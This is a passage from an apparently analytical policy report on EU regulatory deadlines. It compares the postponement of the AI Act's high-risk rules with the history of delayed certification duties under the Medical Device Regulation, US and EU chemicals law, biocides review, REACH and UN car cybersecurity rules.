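Supporters of the postponement argue that companies should have the standards before they have to meet the requirements. Danish Standards gives this as one of the reasons for the delay, and Smith quotes Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for digital policy, making the same case in 2025. The argument is strongest for small providers, who can't easily pay lawyers and engineers to work out what "appropriate" means. National authorities were also late, which strengthens the argument because the rules would have applied unevenly from one country to the next.

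The Commission estimated that its whole proposal would save between €297 million and €433 million, but that figure covers many other changes and is a poor measure of the value of the delay. The Commission also expected no change in the law's effect on fundamental rights, since the requirements and the systems they cover would stay the same. This ignores the time people spend without protection. A person whom a hiring program rejects in early 2027 has none of the protections that the high-risk rules would have provided, and the grace period extends that gap for older models.

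Some critics wanted the legislature to go further. Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the amendments are "more cosmetic than real" because they only give the EU more time. If the requirements themselves are the problem, finishing the standards will not solve it, and companies will ask for another delay in 2027.

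Civil society groups, by contrast, urged EU leaders in November 2026 to back full enforcement of the Act, according to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. In the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), published three days later, Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho asked the Commission for more openness about how the standards organisations work. More openness might slow the drafting, but the people affected by the standards have a reasonable interest in how the committee decides matters that the legislature left vague, such as how accurate a hiring program should be.

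The Commission carried out no impact assessment, on the grounds that there were no policy options it could meaningfully compare, but there was at least one. The legislature could have kept the original date for the definition of high-risk systems and the duty to report serious incidents, and postponed only the requirements that needed standards. Some companies would not have known whether they were covered, because in November 2025 the Commission was still preparing its guidelines on which systems count as high-risk. Still, uncertainty about who must report an incident is a much smaller burden than uncertainty about how to design and test a whole system, so the case for delaying incident reporting is weak.

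## Too few assessors: the EU Medical Device Regulation

Unlike most providers of stand-alone AI systems, makers of riskier medical devices cannot assess their own products. The EU's Medical Device Regulation of 2017 gave them seven years to replace more than 20,000 certificates, and only a notified body can issue a new one. There were too few notified bodies, and many makers were late with their paperwork. The EU has since extended the final deadline by up to 55 months, but makers have had to report incidents under the new rules since May 2021.

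### Why old certificates stopped counting

In March 2010 French inspectors found that the French company Poly Implant Prothèse had been filling many of its breast implants with industrial instead of medical-grade silicone. Hundreds of thousands of women around the world had its implants. The company held a valid certificate the whole time. Its notified body, TÜV Rheinland of Germany, had audited its quality system for years, but the manufacturer knew when the auditors were coming and hid the industrial silicone. A court in Marseille convicted the founder of fraud in 2013.

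The Commission was already planning to revise the law, and the scandal made this more urgent. It proposed a new regulation in 2012, and Parliament and the Council adopted it in April 2017. Experts from the Commission and other member states now help vet each candidate notified body. Notified bodies must visit makers unannounced at least once every five years. Makers need stronger clinical evidence. Some products also moved into higher risk classes, so makers of reusable surgical instruments and of much medical software needed a notified body for the first time.

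Every old certificate would lapse at the end of a transition period, and a maker that wanted to keep selling had to go through the new assessment. The legislature chose this because the French implants had a certificate too, so an old certificate was weak evidence that a device was safe. The American device law of 1976, by contrast, let most devices already on the market stay on sale indefinitely.

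Each notified body also had to apply for a new designation, because its status under the old laws lapsed. According to the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), a designation took 842 days on average, a third of the seven years between the law's adoption and the date when the last old certificates were due to lapse. In 2020 only 18 bodies had a designation, according to the *Medical Device Survey 2025* by Team-NB, the notified bodies' European association. Makers could not apply for certificates in large numbers until more bodies were designated.

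### The dates and the reasons for moving them

The regulation was due to apply from 26 May 2020. Makers with old certificates could keep selling the same devices until 26 May 2024 if they did not change them significantly. In April 2020 the legislature postponed the start by a year because of the Covid-19 pandemic, but it kept the 2024 date.

In March 2023 the EU moved that date too. High-risk devices, such as pacemakers and most other implants, now have until the end of 2027, and other devices until the end of 2028. The Commission said that notified bodies lacked capacity and many makers were not ready. It argued that without more time, devices would disappear from the market and patients would be at risk. Makers of custom-made high-risk implants, whom the original transition did not cover, got until May 2026 to have their quality systems certified.

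In vitro diagnostics (tests on samples such as blood) have their own regulation, also adopted in 2017. Manufacturers could previously declare most tests compliant themselves, but the new regulation requires a notified body to assess most of them. It took effect on schedule on 26 May 2022. Four months earlier, however, the legislature, again citing the pandemic, had given tests already on sale until 2025, 2026 or 2027 to comply, depending on risk. In 2024 it moved these deadlines to the end of 2027, 2028 and 2029 because many manufacturers had still not applied for certificates and laboratories might have run short of tests. The United States has also had difficulty regulating tests, and a court there struck down a federal rule on laboratory tests in 2025.

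| Duty | Date first enacted | Date now in law | Slip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring and incident reporting, all devices | 26 May 2020 | 26 May 2021 | 12 months |
| Certificate for a new device | 26 May 2020 | 26 May 2021 | 12 months |
| New certificate in place of an old one, high-risk devices | 26 May 2024 | 31 December 2027 | 43 months |
| New certificate in place of an old one, other devices | 26 May 2024 | 31 December 2028 | 55 months |
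| Monitoring and incident reporting, all diagnostics | 26 May 2022 | 26 May 2022 | None |
| Certificate for a new diagnostic | 26 May 2022 | 26 May 2022 | None |
| New certificate in place of an old one, diagnostics | 26 May 2024 | 31 December 2027 | 43 months |
| First certificate for diagnostics already on sale | 26 May 2022 | End of 2027, 2028 or 2029 | 67 to 91 months |

The slips for legacy products are not final, because none of those dates has passed yet.

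Runtime duties slipped much less than the duty to recertify legacy products, as the claim predicts. But companies launching new devices have needed a certificate since the day the reporting duties began, and the long delays apply only to products that hospitals were already using. One likely reason is that many patients depend on an old pump and would lose it if its certificate were missing, whereas no patient yet depends on a new pump whose launch is delayed.

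### Reporting without the database

Legacy devices got extra time for their certificates but not for the runtime duties. Article 120 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2017/745 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2017) applies the new rules on surveillance, incident reporting and registration to them from 26 May 2021. The maker of an insulin pump with an old certificate must therefore report a serious incident within 15 days of learning of it. The limit is 10 days if a patient has died or their health has seriously and unexpectedly worsened, and two days for a serious threat to public health. The makers of riskier devices must also write periodic safety reports. The European Commission's *Q&A on practical aspects related to the implementation of Regulation (EU) 2023/607* (2023) explains that a legacy device's risk class under the old law determines what its maker must do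 for these reports.

The reporting duty started in May 2021 even though Eudamed, the new EU database through which makers were supposed to submit their reports, was not ready. The legislature had provided for this, so makers sent their reports to national authorities as they had under the old law. A maker whose notified body was not yet designated had no comparable fallback.

Runtime duties were also a smaller change for these makers than certification. The old law already required them to report serious incidents, so they had staff and procedures for it. A new certificate could require clinical evidence that a maker had never collected. The medical device case therefore can't show whether an entirely new reporting duty would have started as smoothly.

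### The queue in October 2022

The Austrian National Public Health Institute's *Study supporting the monitoring of the availability of medical devices* (2026) contains the full series of application and certificate counts that notified bodies have reported since February 2021, first to the Commission and later to a study team it hired. By October 2022 makers had filed 8,120 applications and notified bodies had issued 1,990 certificates, 921 of them since April. The Commission counted 21,376 old certificates due to expire between January 2023 and May 2024, about 17,000 of them in the first five months of 2024. Many makers had probably renewed their old certificates shortly before May 2021, when notified bodies had to stop issuing them.

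If each old certificate needed one new one, and notified bodies kept to the pace of the previous six months, the work would have taken more than eleven years:

21,376 ÷ (2 × 921 a year) ≈ 11.6 years

Notified bodies were more optimistic, estimating that they would have issued about 7,000 certificates by May 2024 and could complete the transition by December 2027. The first estimate was slightly low, as they had already issued 6,978 by the end of February 2024. The monthly pace rose from about 150 in 2022 to more than 500 in 2025. Projections made early in such a transition can be badly wrong, because new assessors are still being trained and most candidate bodies are still waiting for designation.

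But even this faster pace was not enough to meet the original deadline of 26 May 2024. Linear interpolation between the survey rounds before and after that date puts the number of certificates notified bodies had issued by then at about 8,400, some 13,000 fewer than the number of old certificates due to expire. Manufacturers might have moved faster if the deadline had not changed, but notified bodies could hardly have done two and a half times as much work in the same period.

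The national authorities and the Commission tried other remedies before changing the law. In August 2022 they agreed on 19 measures, including allowing partly remote audits and making it easier for notified bodies to hire qualified staff. The Commission also postponed the first full re-examination of the notified bodies, to free up time for them and their supervising authorities. It concluded that these steps would not be enough and proposed the extension on 6 January 2023. Almost every health minister who spoke at a Council meeting the month before had supported an extension. The amendment took effect on 20 March, ten weeks after the proposal and without an impact assessment.

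### An extension with conditions

The 2023 extension gave extra time only to makers that, by 26 May 2024, had a quality management system that met the new regulation and had applied to a notified body for a certificate. The maker and the notified body then had to sign a contract by 26 September 2024. The device also had to keep meeting the old law, pose no unacceptable risk and undergo no significant change in its design or purpose. For makers that did not apply, the transition ended in May 2024 as originally planned.

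Applications rose sharply as the date approached. Makers filed about 650 a month from November 2023 to February 2024, about 1,400 a month from March to June, and about 510 a month from July to October. Signed contracts also rose, from roughly 320 a month before March 2024 to roughly 680 a month from March to October. The legislature used the same method for diagnostics in 2024, with a first application deadline in May 2025. Makers filed 688 applications for diagnostics in the four months to June 2025, compared with 195 in the previous four and 221 in the next four.

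The timing is good evidence that the conditions worked, since it is hard to think of another reason why applications would more than double and then fall back. The conditions also showed which makers intended to continue, and gave notified bodies contracts they could use to plan their work.

However, the conditions only required makers to sign up for assessment. The legislature did not require notified bodies to check a maker's new quality system by May 2024, because filing an application counted as implicit confirmation that the system complied. Under the Commission's guidance, a notified body did not have to review the whole application before signing an agreement, and the assessment might not take place until 2028. So a maker could meet every condition in 2024 and deliver its technical documentation years later. The amendment also let a maker sell the old version of a device alongside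 the newly certified one until the end of the transition, which further reduced the pressure to finish.

### The queue in February 2026

By the end of February 2026 notified bodies had received 32,898 applications. They had issued 18,010 certificates and refused 989 applications. That leaves a rough figure for open files:

32,898 − 18,010 − 989 = 13,899

Between October 2024 and October 2025 the number of certificates grew by 7,010, or about 584 a month. At that pace, clearing the open files would take about two years, until roughly February 2028, which is two months after the deadline for high-risk devices and ten months before the deadline for the rest.

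Two years is probably too optimistic, partly because of how notified bodies count. A few changed their method in late 2025, and the total rose by only 503 in the next four months. Over the whole year to February 2026 the pace was 486 a month, which would mean about 29 months. A separate count in the same survey shows 539 certificates a month in January and February 2026, after the change, so notified bodies had probably not slowed much.

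One application can also lead to several certificates, so subtracting certificates from applications makes the queue look shorter than it is. Applications that makers withdrew stay in the total, which makes the queue look longer. The survey doesn't show how many they withdrew.

A more serious problem is that 9,724 of the applications only ask for changes to certificates issued under the new regulation. Similarly, only 9,664 of the certificates are first-time ones, and the rest are mostly reissues. Setting both aside gives a better idea of how far makers have got in moving to the new regulation:

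32,898 − 9,724 − 9,664 − 989 = 12,521

So nearly the whole queue seems to be first-time applications. Notified bodies issued about 350 first-time certificates a month in the year to October 2025, and about 200 a month in early 2026, after the change in counting. At those rates, clearing the first-time queue would take three to five years, longer than either deadline allows. These estimates have the same problems with withdrawals and matching, and some of the open files are for new products that the deadlines don't cover. Notified bodies could also assess the legacy devices first.

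An earlier round of the survey supports the longer estimates. In December 2025, 22 of 52 notified bodies told the Austrian National Public Health Institute that fewer than a quarter of their clients with old certificates had moved all the devices they intended to keep. None reported that all of its clients had finished. Makers also still file roughly 280 to 420 new applications a month, so notified bodies can't devote all their time to the existing queue.

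The queue for diagnostics looks much shorter. By February 2026, notified bodies had received 3,418 applications, issued 2,318 certificates and refused 145 applications. At the pace of the year to October 2025, about 77 a month, they would clear the queue in roughly a year. But makers of lower-risk tests had until May 2026 or May 2027 to apply, so many had probably not yet done so.

### Makers or assessors

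In 2023 the Commission blamed both device makers and notified bodies. More recent evidence suggests that makers are more at fault, but most of it comes from notified bodies, which have an interest in blaming makers.

Many applications are incomplete when they arrive. In February 2026, 38 of 52 notified bodies estimated that at most half of the submissions they received had all the necessary documents. Completeness has improved, however. According to Team-NB, the share of its members that found fewer than a quarter of files complete fell from 57% in 2021 to 23% in 2025.

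In December 2025, 48 of 52 notified bodies also said that makers asked, after signing, to postpone delivering their technical documentation, and 20 of those 48 said that this affected more than half of their files. All but two said that it disrupted their schedules. Of the 52, 48 were accepting new clients, and lack of resources accounted for only 30 of the 524 reasons they gave for refusing applications. Far more often, the product was outside the body's field or the application was incomplete.

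Assessments are still slow. Most notified bodies take 13 to 18 months from contract to certificate for a quality system. When a product certificate is also needed, four in ten notified bodies take longer than 18 months. Nobody can say precisely how much of that time a file spends with the manufacturer and how much with the notified body, because only 17 of 53 notified bodies have a monitoring system that can supply data on timelines.

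The incomplete files may not be entirely the makers' fault. About 90% of notified bodies' clients are small or medium-sized companies, many with fewer than 50 employees. The European Parliament's *Simplifying and reducing the burden of the rules on medical devices* (2025), a summary of the Commission's latest reform proposal, notes that notified bodies and authorities apply the requirements differently. This can make it hard for a small company to find out what a complete file must contain. Providers of AI systems have the same difficulty working out what "appropriate" accuracy means, except that device makers can get a different answer from each notified body.

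### Fewer assessors after the extension

The extension was meant to give notified bodies time to do the work, and the number of designated bodies rose from 36 in 2022 to 52 in 2025. But in 2025 Team-NB's members reported their first fall in staff in more than ten years. The number of in-house assessment staff fell by 8%, and the number of outside contractors by 21%.

The official survey found a smaller change, with 6,198 full-time equivalent staff in December 2025, 1% fewer than in June. The number doing assessments was almost unchanged, with 4% more employees and 11% fewer contractors. Both surveys can be accurate, since Team-NB's covers 41 bodies over a whole year and the official one covers 53 over six months. If most of the cuts came in early 2025, only Team-NB's figures would show them. At the least, the number of assessors had stopped growing while more than 12,000 files were waiting.

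Output is harder to judge. Team-NB's members issued about 4,300 device certificates in 2025, down from about 4,800 in 2024. The official series shows faster growth up to October 2025, but the later recount may have removed some of that growth.

Postponement may itself have caused the cuts, because most notified bodies are businesses that need steady work to pay their staff. Suppose, for illustration, that a notified body employs 100 assessors who can each finish four files a year, and its clients have 800 files to get through in two years, enough to keep everyone busy. The legislature then extends the deadline to five years. If the files came in evenly, the body would have 160 a year, enough work for only 40 assessors, so it lets the other 60 go. But the clients are in no hurry, and half of the files arrive in the fifth year. The remaining staff can finish only 160 of those 400 files. The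 other 240 miss the deadline, and the manufacturers have a good argument for another extension.

Rehiring would not solve this quickly, because the regulation requires product reviewers to have four years of relevant professional experience, and a notified body still has to train them and authorise them for particular types of device.

None of the surveys asked notified bodies why they cut staff, so this explanation is unproven. Work under the old law was also ending, and notified bodies may have hired too many people in 2023 and 2024. But the explanation fits the reports of postponed documentation and the larger cuts among contractors, who are the easiest to let go when files do not arrive. The 2023 conditions brought forward the contracts but not the assessment work. If the explanation is right, a legislature that postpones a certification duty to wait for more assessors should also require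 makers to deliver their files at intervals during the extra time.

### The reform proposed in December 2025

On 16 December 2025 the Commission proposed to simplify both regulations. *Medical devices* (Amand-Eeckhout, 2026), a briefing from the European Parliament's research service, reports that the Commission's own evaluation found unnecessary costs, administrative bottlenecks and delays in patients' access to devices. The Commission expects the changes to save €3.3 billion a year, mostly in administrative costs. It also wants closer EU supervision of notified bodies and a larger role for the European Medicines Agency.

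The proposed change that matters most for the queue is an end to certificate renewals. Certificates are now valid for at most five years. The proposal would remove this limit and have notified bodies carry out periodic reviews instead, with the effort depending on the device's risk, as the dentists' association CED (2026) explains. Notified bodies issued their first certificates under the new regulation several years ago, so renewals now compete with first-time applications for the same assessors. Ending renewals would free some capacity without postponing anything, but makers and patients would lose a full re-examination every five years.

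The French Sénat sees the repeated extensions as increasingly clear evidence that the 2017 rules were unsuitable and needed a deeper revision. If the requirements are too heavy for small companies making low-risk products, more assessors would shorten the queue, but many makers would still not apply. Unsuitable rules and a shortage of assessors probably both contributed to the delays. The growth in certificates since 2022 shows that capacity was a real limit, but incomplete and postponed files also held up certification.

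The legislature had not adopted the reform by early December 2026. Parliament's health committee had approved a position that largely keeps the Commission's text, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament's public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. The Council adopted its position on 8 December, according to *Medizinprodukte*, a statement by TÜV-Verband, the association of German testing companies. The statement also warned that fewer independent checks would leave safety gaps. Parliament and the Council still have to negotiate a common text, so the political agreement the Commission wanted by the end of the year looks unlikely. Until the law changes, the deadlines at the end of 2027 and 2028 stand, but a maker with a signed contract and an unfinished file has a new reason to wait, since the rules may soon be lighter.

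## Products already on sale: chemicals and older medical devices

The longest delays under the EU's Medical Device Regulation apply to devices that hospitals were already using when the rules changed. Chemicals already on sale pose the same problem on a much larger scale. When the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) began reviewing new chemicals in 1979, about 62,000 were already on the market, and the agency had little safety data on most of them.

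As with medical devices, people already rely on the older chemicals, so it is hard to withdraw them while a regulator waits for a file. There are also far more of them, and their makers never had to collect the data that a new law demands. Collecting it can take years if it requires a long-term animal study.

A legislature can exempt products already on sale, set dates by which companies must file data on them, or have an authority review them one by one. An exemption creates no work, filing dates put the work on companies, and a review programme puts much of it on the authority. Who has to do the work strongly affects whether the dates hold.

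### Exempting old products: the US laws of 1976

Under the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 (TSCA), a company had to notify EPA at least 90 days before it started producing a new chemical. Chemicals already in use needed no notice. EPA could order a company to test an existing chemical only after finding either that it might pose an unreasonable risk, or that it was made in large quantities and people or the environment had substantial exposure to it. EPA also had to find that the existing data were insufficient and that testing was necessary.

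EPA therefore needed evidence about a chemical before it could require testing. By 2005 it had required tests for fewer than 200 of the 62,000 chemicals, according to *Chemical Regulation* (2005), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress.

Restricting an existing chemical was even harder. In 1989 EPA banned most products containing asbestos, a known carcinogen. A federal appeals court struck down the ban in 1991 because EPA had not properly considered milder measures such as labels, according to *What the New TSCA Has Accomplished*, an article on the website of the law firm Wiley. EPA's later attempts to regulate existing chemicals under the old law mostly failed.

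The notice requirement for new chemicals was weak. Companies had to submit any test data they already had but did not have to run tests, and GAO found that they generally didn't. EPA instead estimated toxicity from chemicals with similar molecular structures.

Congress treated medical devices similarly in May 1976. Makers of the riskiest new devices, known as class III, had to prove them safe and effective in a full approval process run by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Class III devices already on sale could stay on the market without this approval until the FDA issued a separate rule requiring it for their type. Until then, a new device of the same type could also avoid full approval if its maker showed that it was "substantially equivalent" to one from before 1976.

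In 1990 Congress told the FDA to decide the status of every remaining device type. In January 2009 GAO found that makers could still use the shorter route for about 20 types, and that the FDA had cleared 228 class III submissions this way in fiscal years 2003 through 2007. Metal-on-metal hip implants were among the last types to be decided. The FDA required full approval for them in February 2016, almost 40 years after the 1976 law and more than five years after one maker had recalled its version worldwide.

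An exemption for products already on sale sets no deadline, so it doesn't count as a delay. The EU AI Act's grace period for systems already sold has part of the same effect.

### From exemption to review: the 2016 reform

In 2016 Congress replaced the exemption for old chemicals with a review programme. EPA had to start evaluating ten chemicals that year and another twenty by the end of 2019, and to begin a new evaluation each time it finished one. It had three years to complete each evaluation, or three and a half with an extension. If it found an unreasonable risk, it had to propose restrictions within a year and finalise them within two.

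GAO's *EPA Chemical Reviews* (2023) found that EPA settled the scope of the first ten evaluations on time and then missed all but one of the later deadlines. EPA said the main reason was a shortage of staff and money. GAO added that the agency had no long-term plan for recruiting and keeping the staff it needed.

The next twenty evaluations were due by mid-2023 at the latest, and EPA finished none of them by then. It completed ten between September 2024 and May 2026, according to the dates in the law firm Beveridge & Diamond's *TSCA Mid-Year Update* (2026). A court order gives it until 31 December 2026 to finish the rest, 42 months after the original deadline. EPA looks unlikely to meet that date either. It released drafts for two of the remaining ten only on 27 August and 2 September, according to Bergeson's *EPA Releases Draft Risk Evaluations for trans-1,2-Dichloroethylene and 1,2-Dichloropropane*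 (2026). Comments on the second closed on 3 November, which left EPA eight weeks to read them and finish.

Completing an evaluation doesn't by itself restrict a chemical. EPA completed its evaluation of 1-bromopropane, a solvent, in August 2020 and proposed restrictions in August 2024, three years late. By mid-2026 it had not finalised them, and it still had to issue proposals for fourteen other chemicals.

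Even without delays, the programme could cover only a small part of the market. Twenty evaluations every three years is fewer than seven a year. In early 2022 companies were actively making or using 42,039 of the listed chemicals:

42,039 ÷ (20 ÷ 3 a year) ≈ 6,300 years

Most of these chemicals probably don't need a full evaluation, and EPA can mark harmless ones as low priority. But EPA finished only about 22 evaluations in the first ten years, so most old chemicals are still exempt in practice.

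Congress did attach one consequence to missing a deadline. States generally may not pass new restrictions on a chemical while EPA evaluates it, but they may once EPA misses its deadline. By May 2026 a missed deadline had opened more than a dozen chemicals to state rules, according to Bloomberg Government's *Delays in EPA's Chemical Risk Analyses Invite State Regulations* (2026). Few states had written such rules, so the pressure on EPA was still weak.

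The reform also turned the notice for new chemicals into something closer to a certification duty. Before 2016, a company could start production if EPA had not acted within 90 days. Now EPA must first make a formal finding about the chemical's risk. From 2017 to 2022, it typically finished fewer than 10% of these reviews within 90 days, and on 1 June 2026 it had a backlog of 571 submissions. When EPA is late, companies can keep selling old chemicals but can't sell new ones, so they have a strong reason to complain about delays to new chemicals.

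### Reviewing one by one: biocides in the EU

Biocides are products such as disinfectants, insect sprays, rat poisons and wood preservatives. The EU decided in 1998 to review every active substance already used in them. A company submits a file on the substance, one member state's authority evaluates it, the other member states check the evaluation, and the Commission decides. The Commission decides separately for each type of product, so a substance used in both hand gel and wood preservative needs two decisions.

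The review started in 2000 and was supposed to take ten years. The explanatory memorandum to the European Commission's draft *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... amending Regulation (EU) No 528/2012* (2023) describes the earlier extensions, and the Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1398* (2024) made the latest one.

| Year of decision | End date of the review | Time added |
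|---|---|---|
| 1998 | 14 May 2010 | – |
| 2009 | 14 May 2014 | 4 years |
| 2013 | 31 December 2024 | 10 years 7 months |
| 2024 | 31 December 2030 | 6 years |

The review will finish more than 20 years late even if it meets the 2030 date. By the end of 2019 the European Commission had taken 252 decisions, 35% of the total, and 474 were still pending, according to its *Implementation of Regulation 528/2012* (2021). By 1 October 2023 the share had reached 46%. At that pace, about three percentage points a year, the review would end around 2042. To finish by 2030, it would have to move two and a half times as fast.

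The Commission mainly blames the national authorities, which have too few staff. From 2014 to 2018 they sent 130 evaluations to the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA), which organises checks by other member states. Only one of these was sent in 2018, and seven more were sent in 2019. Some companies could not find any member state willing to take their file. By late 2023, letters from the Commission to the responsible ministers, action plans and €10 million in grants had brought no significant improvement. In 2025 ECHA's committee on biocides delivered more opinions than planned, but ECHA's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) still describes progress on the review as limited.

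Applicants were partly at fault, since they often sent extra data late. The requirements also changed while the files, most of them submitted between 2004 and 2008, were waiting. In June 2018 new criteria came into force for endocrine disruptors, substances that interfere with hormones, and many files then needed further studies. If the review had finished in 2010 or 2014, these criteria would have mattered only when an approval came up for renewal. A long review therefore creates more work, because the science advances and old files no longer contain all the data reviewers need.

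Companies that pay for studies can charge competitors for using them. This protection was due to end in 2025, when the legislature had expected the review to be over. Because of the delay, the EU passed another law in 2026 that extended the protection to the end of 2030 for substances still undecided in June 2018, according to The Brussels Times' *EU law extends biocide data protection amid market fairness debates*.

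Meanwhile, several tens of thousands of products remain on sale under national rules. In many member states, a company only has to notify the authorities before selling one. Companies therefore lose little by waiting, and some gain, because a substance that fails the review has to leave the market. The Commission thinks the delay also discourages innovation, since new substances must compete with old ones that nobody has yet restricted. Authorities evaluated only ten new substances between September 2013 and the end of 2019, although high application costs and the small market also explain this.

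### Phasing in by date: REACH

The EU, too, once exempted older industrial chemicals. Until 2007 it required testing before sale only for substances introduced after 1981, which left out about 100,000 older ones. The REACH regulation, adopted in 2006, ended this exemption by requiring any company that made or imported at least one tonne of a substance a year to register it, with data on its properties and hazards. Larger quantities required more data.

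Companies that gave notice of an old substance in 2008 could keep selling it until a date that depended mainly on the quantity:

| Quantity per company per year | Registration deadline | Slip |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 tonnes or more, and smaller amounts of the most hazardous substances | 30 November 2010 | None |
| 100 to 1,000 tonnes | 31 May 2013 | None |
| 1 to 100 tonnes | 31 May 2018 | None |

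All three REACH registration deadlines held. Companies had filed nearly 90,000 registrations by the last one, according to Citeline's *REACH Phase-In Registration Is Over. Now What?*. REACH is therefore a clear exception to the tendency of pre-market duties to slip, even though it applied to products already on sale.

The deadline held partly because the authorities had little to do when it arrived. ECHA checks whether a file is complete, and the regulation expressly excludes judging the quality of the data at that stage. A company needs a complete file to get its registration number and keep selling, so the consequences of missing the deadline fell on companies, which could avoid them by preparing their files. Starting with the largest quantities also spread the work over a decade and gave smaller firms the most time.

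ECHA examines a sample of the files later. Over five years it evaluated more than 10,000 and issued 1,198 decisions demanding 6,693 further items of information, according to CIRS Group's *ECHA releases five year operation report on REACH and CLP regulations*, a consultancy's summary of a 2026 ECHA report. Suppose ECHA had had to examine every file at that pace before a sale could continue:

90,000 ÷ (10,000 ÷ 5 a year) = 45 years

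The real figure would be lower, because companies that sell the same substance share much of their data. Still, a certification duty on this scale would almost certainly have slipped.

Keeping the dates led to weak files. The 1,198 decisions requested between five and six missing items each. According to the same summary, only 34.5% of the substances sold in quantities above 100 tonnes, which companies had to register by 2013, have been checked. SpecialChem's *ECHA report highlights shift toward substance evaluation under REACH and CLP* (2026) notes that companies are also slow to update their registrations.

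Poor files then delay the authorities' own work. Unreliable data from industry stalled in-depth safety checks on nearly two in three priority chemicals, according to *Half of checked chemicals unsafe for current use, officials find* (Benakis, 2019). Authorities pick these chemicals because they already suspect a problem, so neither that figure nor the one in the title applies to all of the roughly 22,000 registered substances, though good data matter most for the suspect ones.

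Some importers skip registration. Inspectors in the European Economic Area made 2,603 checks on imports, and Transition Pathways, an EU website for industry, reports that about one in three substances in the mixtures they checked were unregistered.

The filing deadlines held while scrutiny of the filings lagged, as one would expect of a duty to file. The EU's result is still better than the American one. The EU has a file on every registered substance, a named company responsible for it, and the power to demand missing information. Under the old American law, EPA ordered few tests and relied on a voluntary scheme for data on about 2,800 chemicals.

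A filing duty can also slip if the required data is expensive. When Britain left the EU, it copied REACH into its own law and let companies carry over their EU registrations with little more than basic details. To supply the full data, many would have had to buy access again to studies they shared with European partners. In 2023 the government postponed the dates for supplying it by three years. Most files at the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the British regulator, still contained little data at the end of 2025, according to HSE's *Information on evaluation activity in 2025 (Article 54 reporting)*. HSE completed checks on 13 files that year, all for substances outside the transitional arrangements.

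### Duties to pass on information

Chemicals laws also require companies to tell others what they know about a substance, whether or not anyone has reviewed it. Under REACH, suppliers of hazardous chemicals had to give business customers a safety data sheet describing the dangers and the precautions to take from June 2007, a year before registration opened and three and a half years before its first deadline. This duty was easy to start on time because earlier EU law already required such sheets. From October 2008, when ECHA listed the first substances of very high concern, sellers also had to tell buyers if a product contained more than 0.1% of one of them.

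In the United States, the duty to report evidence that a chemical poses a substantial risk took effect in January 1977. GAO describes this duty as part of the original Act. It covered the 62,000 old chemicals as well as new ones, and it applied without EPA having to make a decision about any particular chemical.

These duties apply to old products immediately, but they only require companies to share information that already exists. A company that has never tested its solvent has little to put on the data sheet and nothing to report to EPA, so for legacy products, information duties can't replace a duty to produce data.

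These duties also slip when an agency has to write a rule first. EPA was due to start collecting reports on past production and use of PFAS, a group of very persistent chemicals, in November 2024. It postponed the start twice, citing problems with its reporting software. In April 2026 it postponed the start a third time, to January 2027 at the latest, up to 26 months late, while it reconsiders the rule. EPA has also moved the deadline for companies to hand over unpublished health and safety studies on 16 chemicals to May 2027, and the law firm Beveridge & Diamond expects it to order few new tests before it has read those studies.

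Some EU duties on biocides depend on the unfinished review. Only companies that hold an authorisation under the biocides regulation must report newly discovered harmful effects, so the duty does not cover the tens of thousands of products still on sale under national rules. The AI Act's monitoring duties for high-risk systems have the same weakness.

The labelling duty applied before the review was finished. Since September 2013, companies that sell goods treated with a biocide, such as mould-resistant paint, have in many cases had to name the substance on the label. Between 2014 and 2018, inspectors found that at least 30% of the treated goods they checked had incorrect or incomplete labels, and in two member states the figure was around 80%.

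## A pre-market requirement that kept its dates: car cybersecurity and software updates

REACH kept its deadlines with a filing duty, which left the authorities little to do when each deadline arrived. Car cybersecurity is the clearest counterexample to the claim that certification duties tend to slip, because in the EU a carmaker must wait for official approval before it can sell. The cybersecurity requirement took effect for new types of car in July 2022 and for all new cars in July 2024, as planned.

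### Type approval

European countries have approved cars by type for decades. A carmaker applies to a national approval authority, which checks the design and a sample vehicle, often through a testing company it has appointed. If the type passes, the maker can build any number of cars to that design, but must issue a certificate of conformity with each one. A new car cannot be registered without this certificate. Other EU countries must accept the approval, so the maker needs only one. The framework law is the European Union's *On the approval and market surveillance of motor vehicles and their trailers* (2018).

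Much of the technical detail comes from the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), where governments negotiate common vehicle regulations. Each country can decide which of them to make compulsory. The European Union's general vehicle safety law, *Regulation (EU) 2019/2144* (2019), makes UN Regulation No. 155 on cybersecurity compulsory. According to *UN R155 compliance*, by the security company VicOne, governments adopted Regulation 155 in June 2020 and it entered into force in January 2021. Regulation 156, on software updates, entered into force on the same day.

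### What a carmaker has to show

UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025) requires a carmaker to get two approvals before it can sell a hatchback that the owner can unlock with a phone.

One certificate covers the carmaker's cybersecurity management system, meaning its procedures for finding and handling threats. These must apply during development, production and the years after production ends, until the last car of the type is off the road. The carmaker must show it can identify risks, test its defences, manage its suppliers, watch for attacks on cars in use and deal with them within a "reasonable timeframe". The certificate lasts at most three years, and the authority can withdraw it earlier.

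The other is an approval for the hatchback itself. The maker must assess every risk to that type, including a long list of threats in an annex, such as manipulated remote keys and dishonest employees with access to the company's servers. It must then protect the car and test the protection. The authority checks the documents and tests a sample vehicle, concentrating on the highest risks. It must refuse approval if the risk assessment is incomplete or the authority has too little information to judge.

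The certificate also carries runtime duties. At least once a year, the maker must report what its monitoring has found, including new attacks, and confirm that its protections still work. If the report is inadequate, the authority may withdraw the certificate. These duties took effect at the same time as the pre-market ones, since a company without a certificate has no monitoring system to report on. The shared start date is evidence against the claim that legislatures schedule runtime duties first.

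Regulation 155 is about as vague as the AI Act. It requires "appropriate and proportionate" protections, and no harmonised standard gives a presumption of conformity. The approval authorities work out the detail themselves. Before granting its first approval, each authority must upload its assessment method to a shared database, where the others have 14 days to comment. A UN working party settles disagreements with a common interpretation that every authority must follow. Authorities could therefore start approving cars while still refining the criteria.

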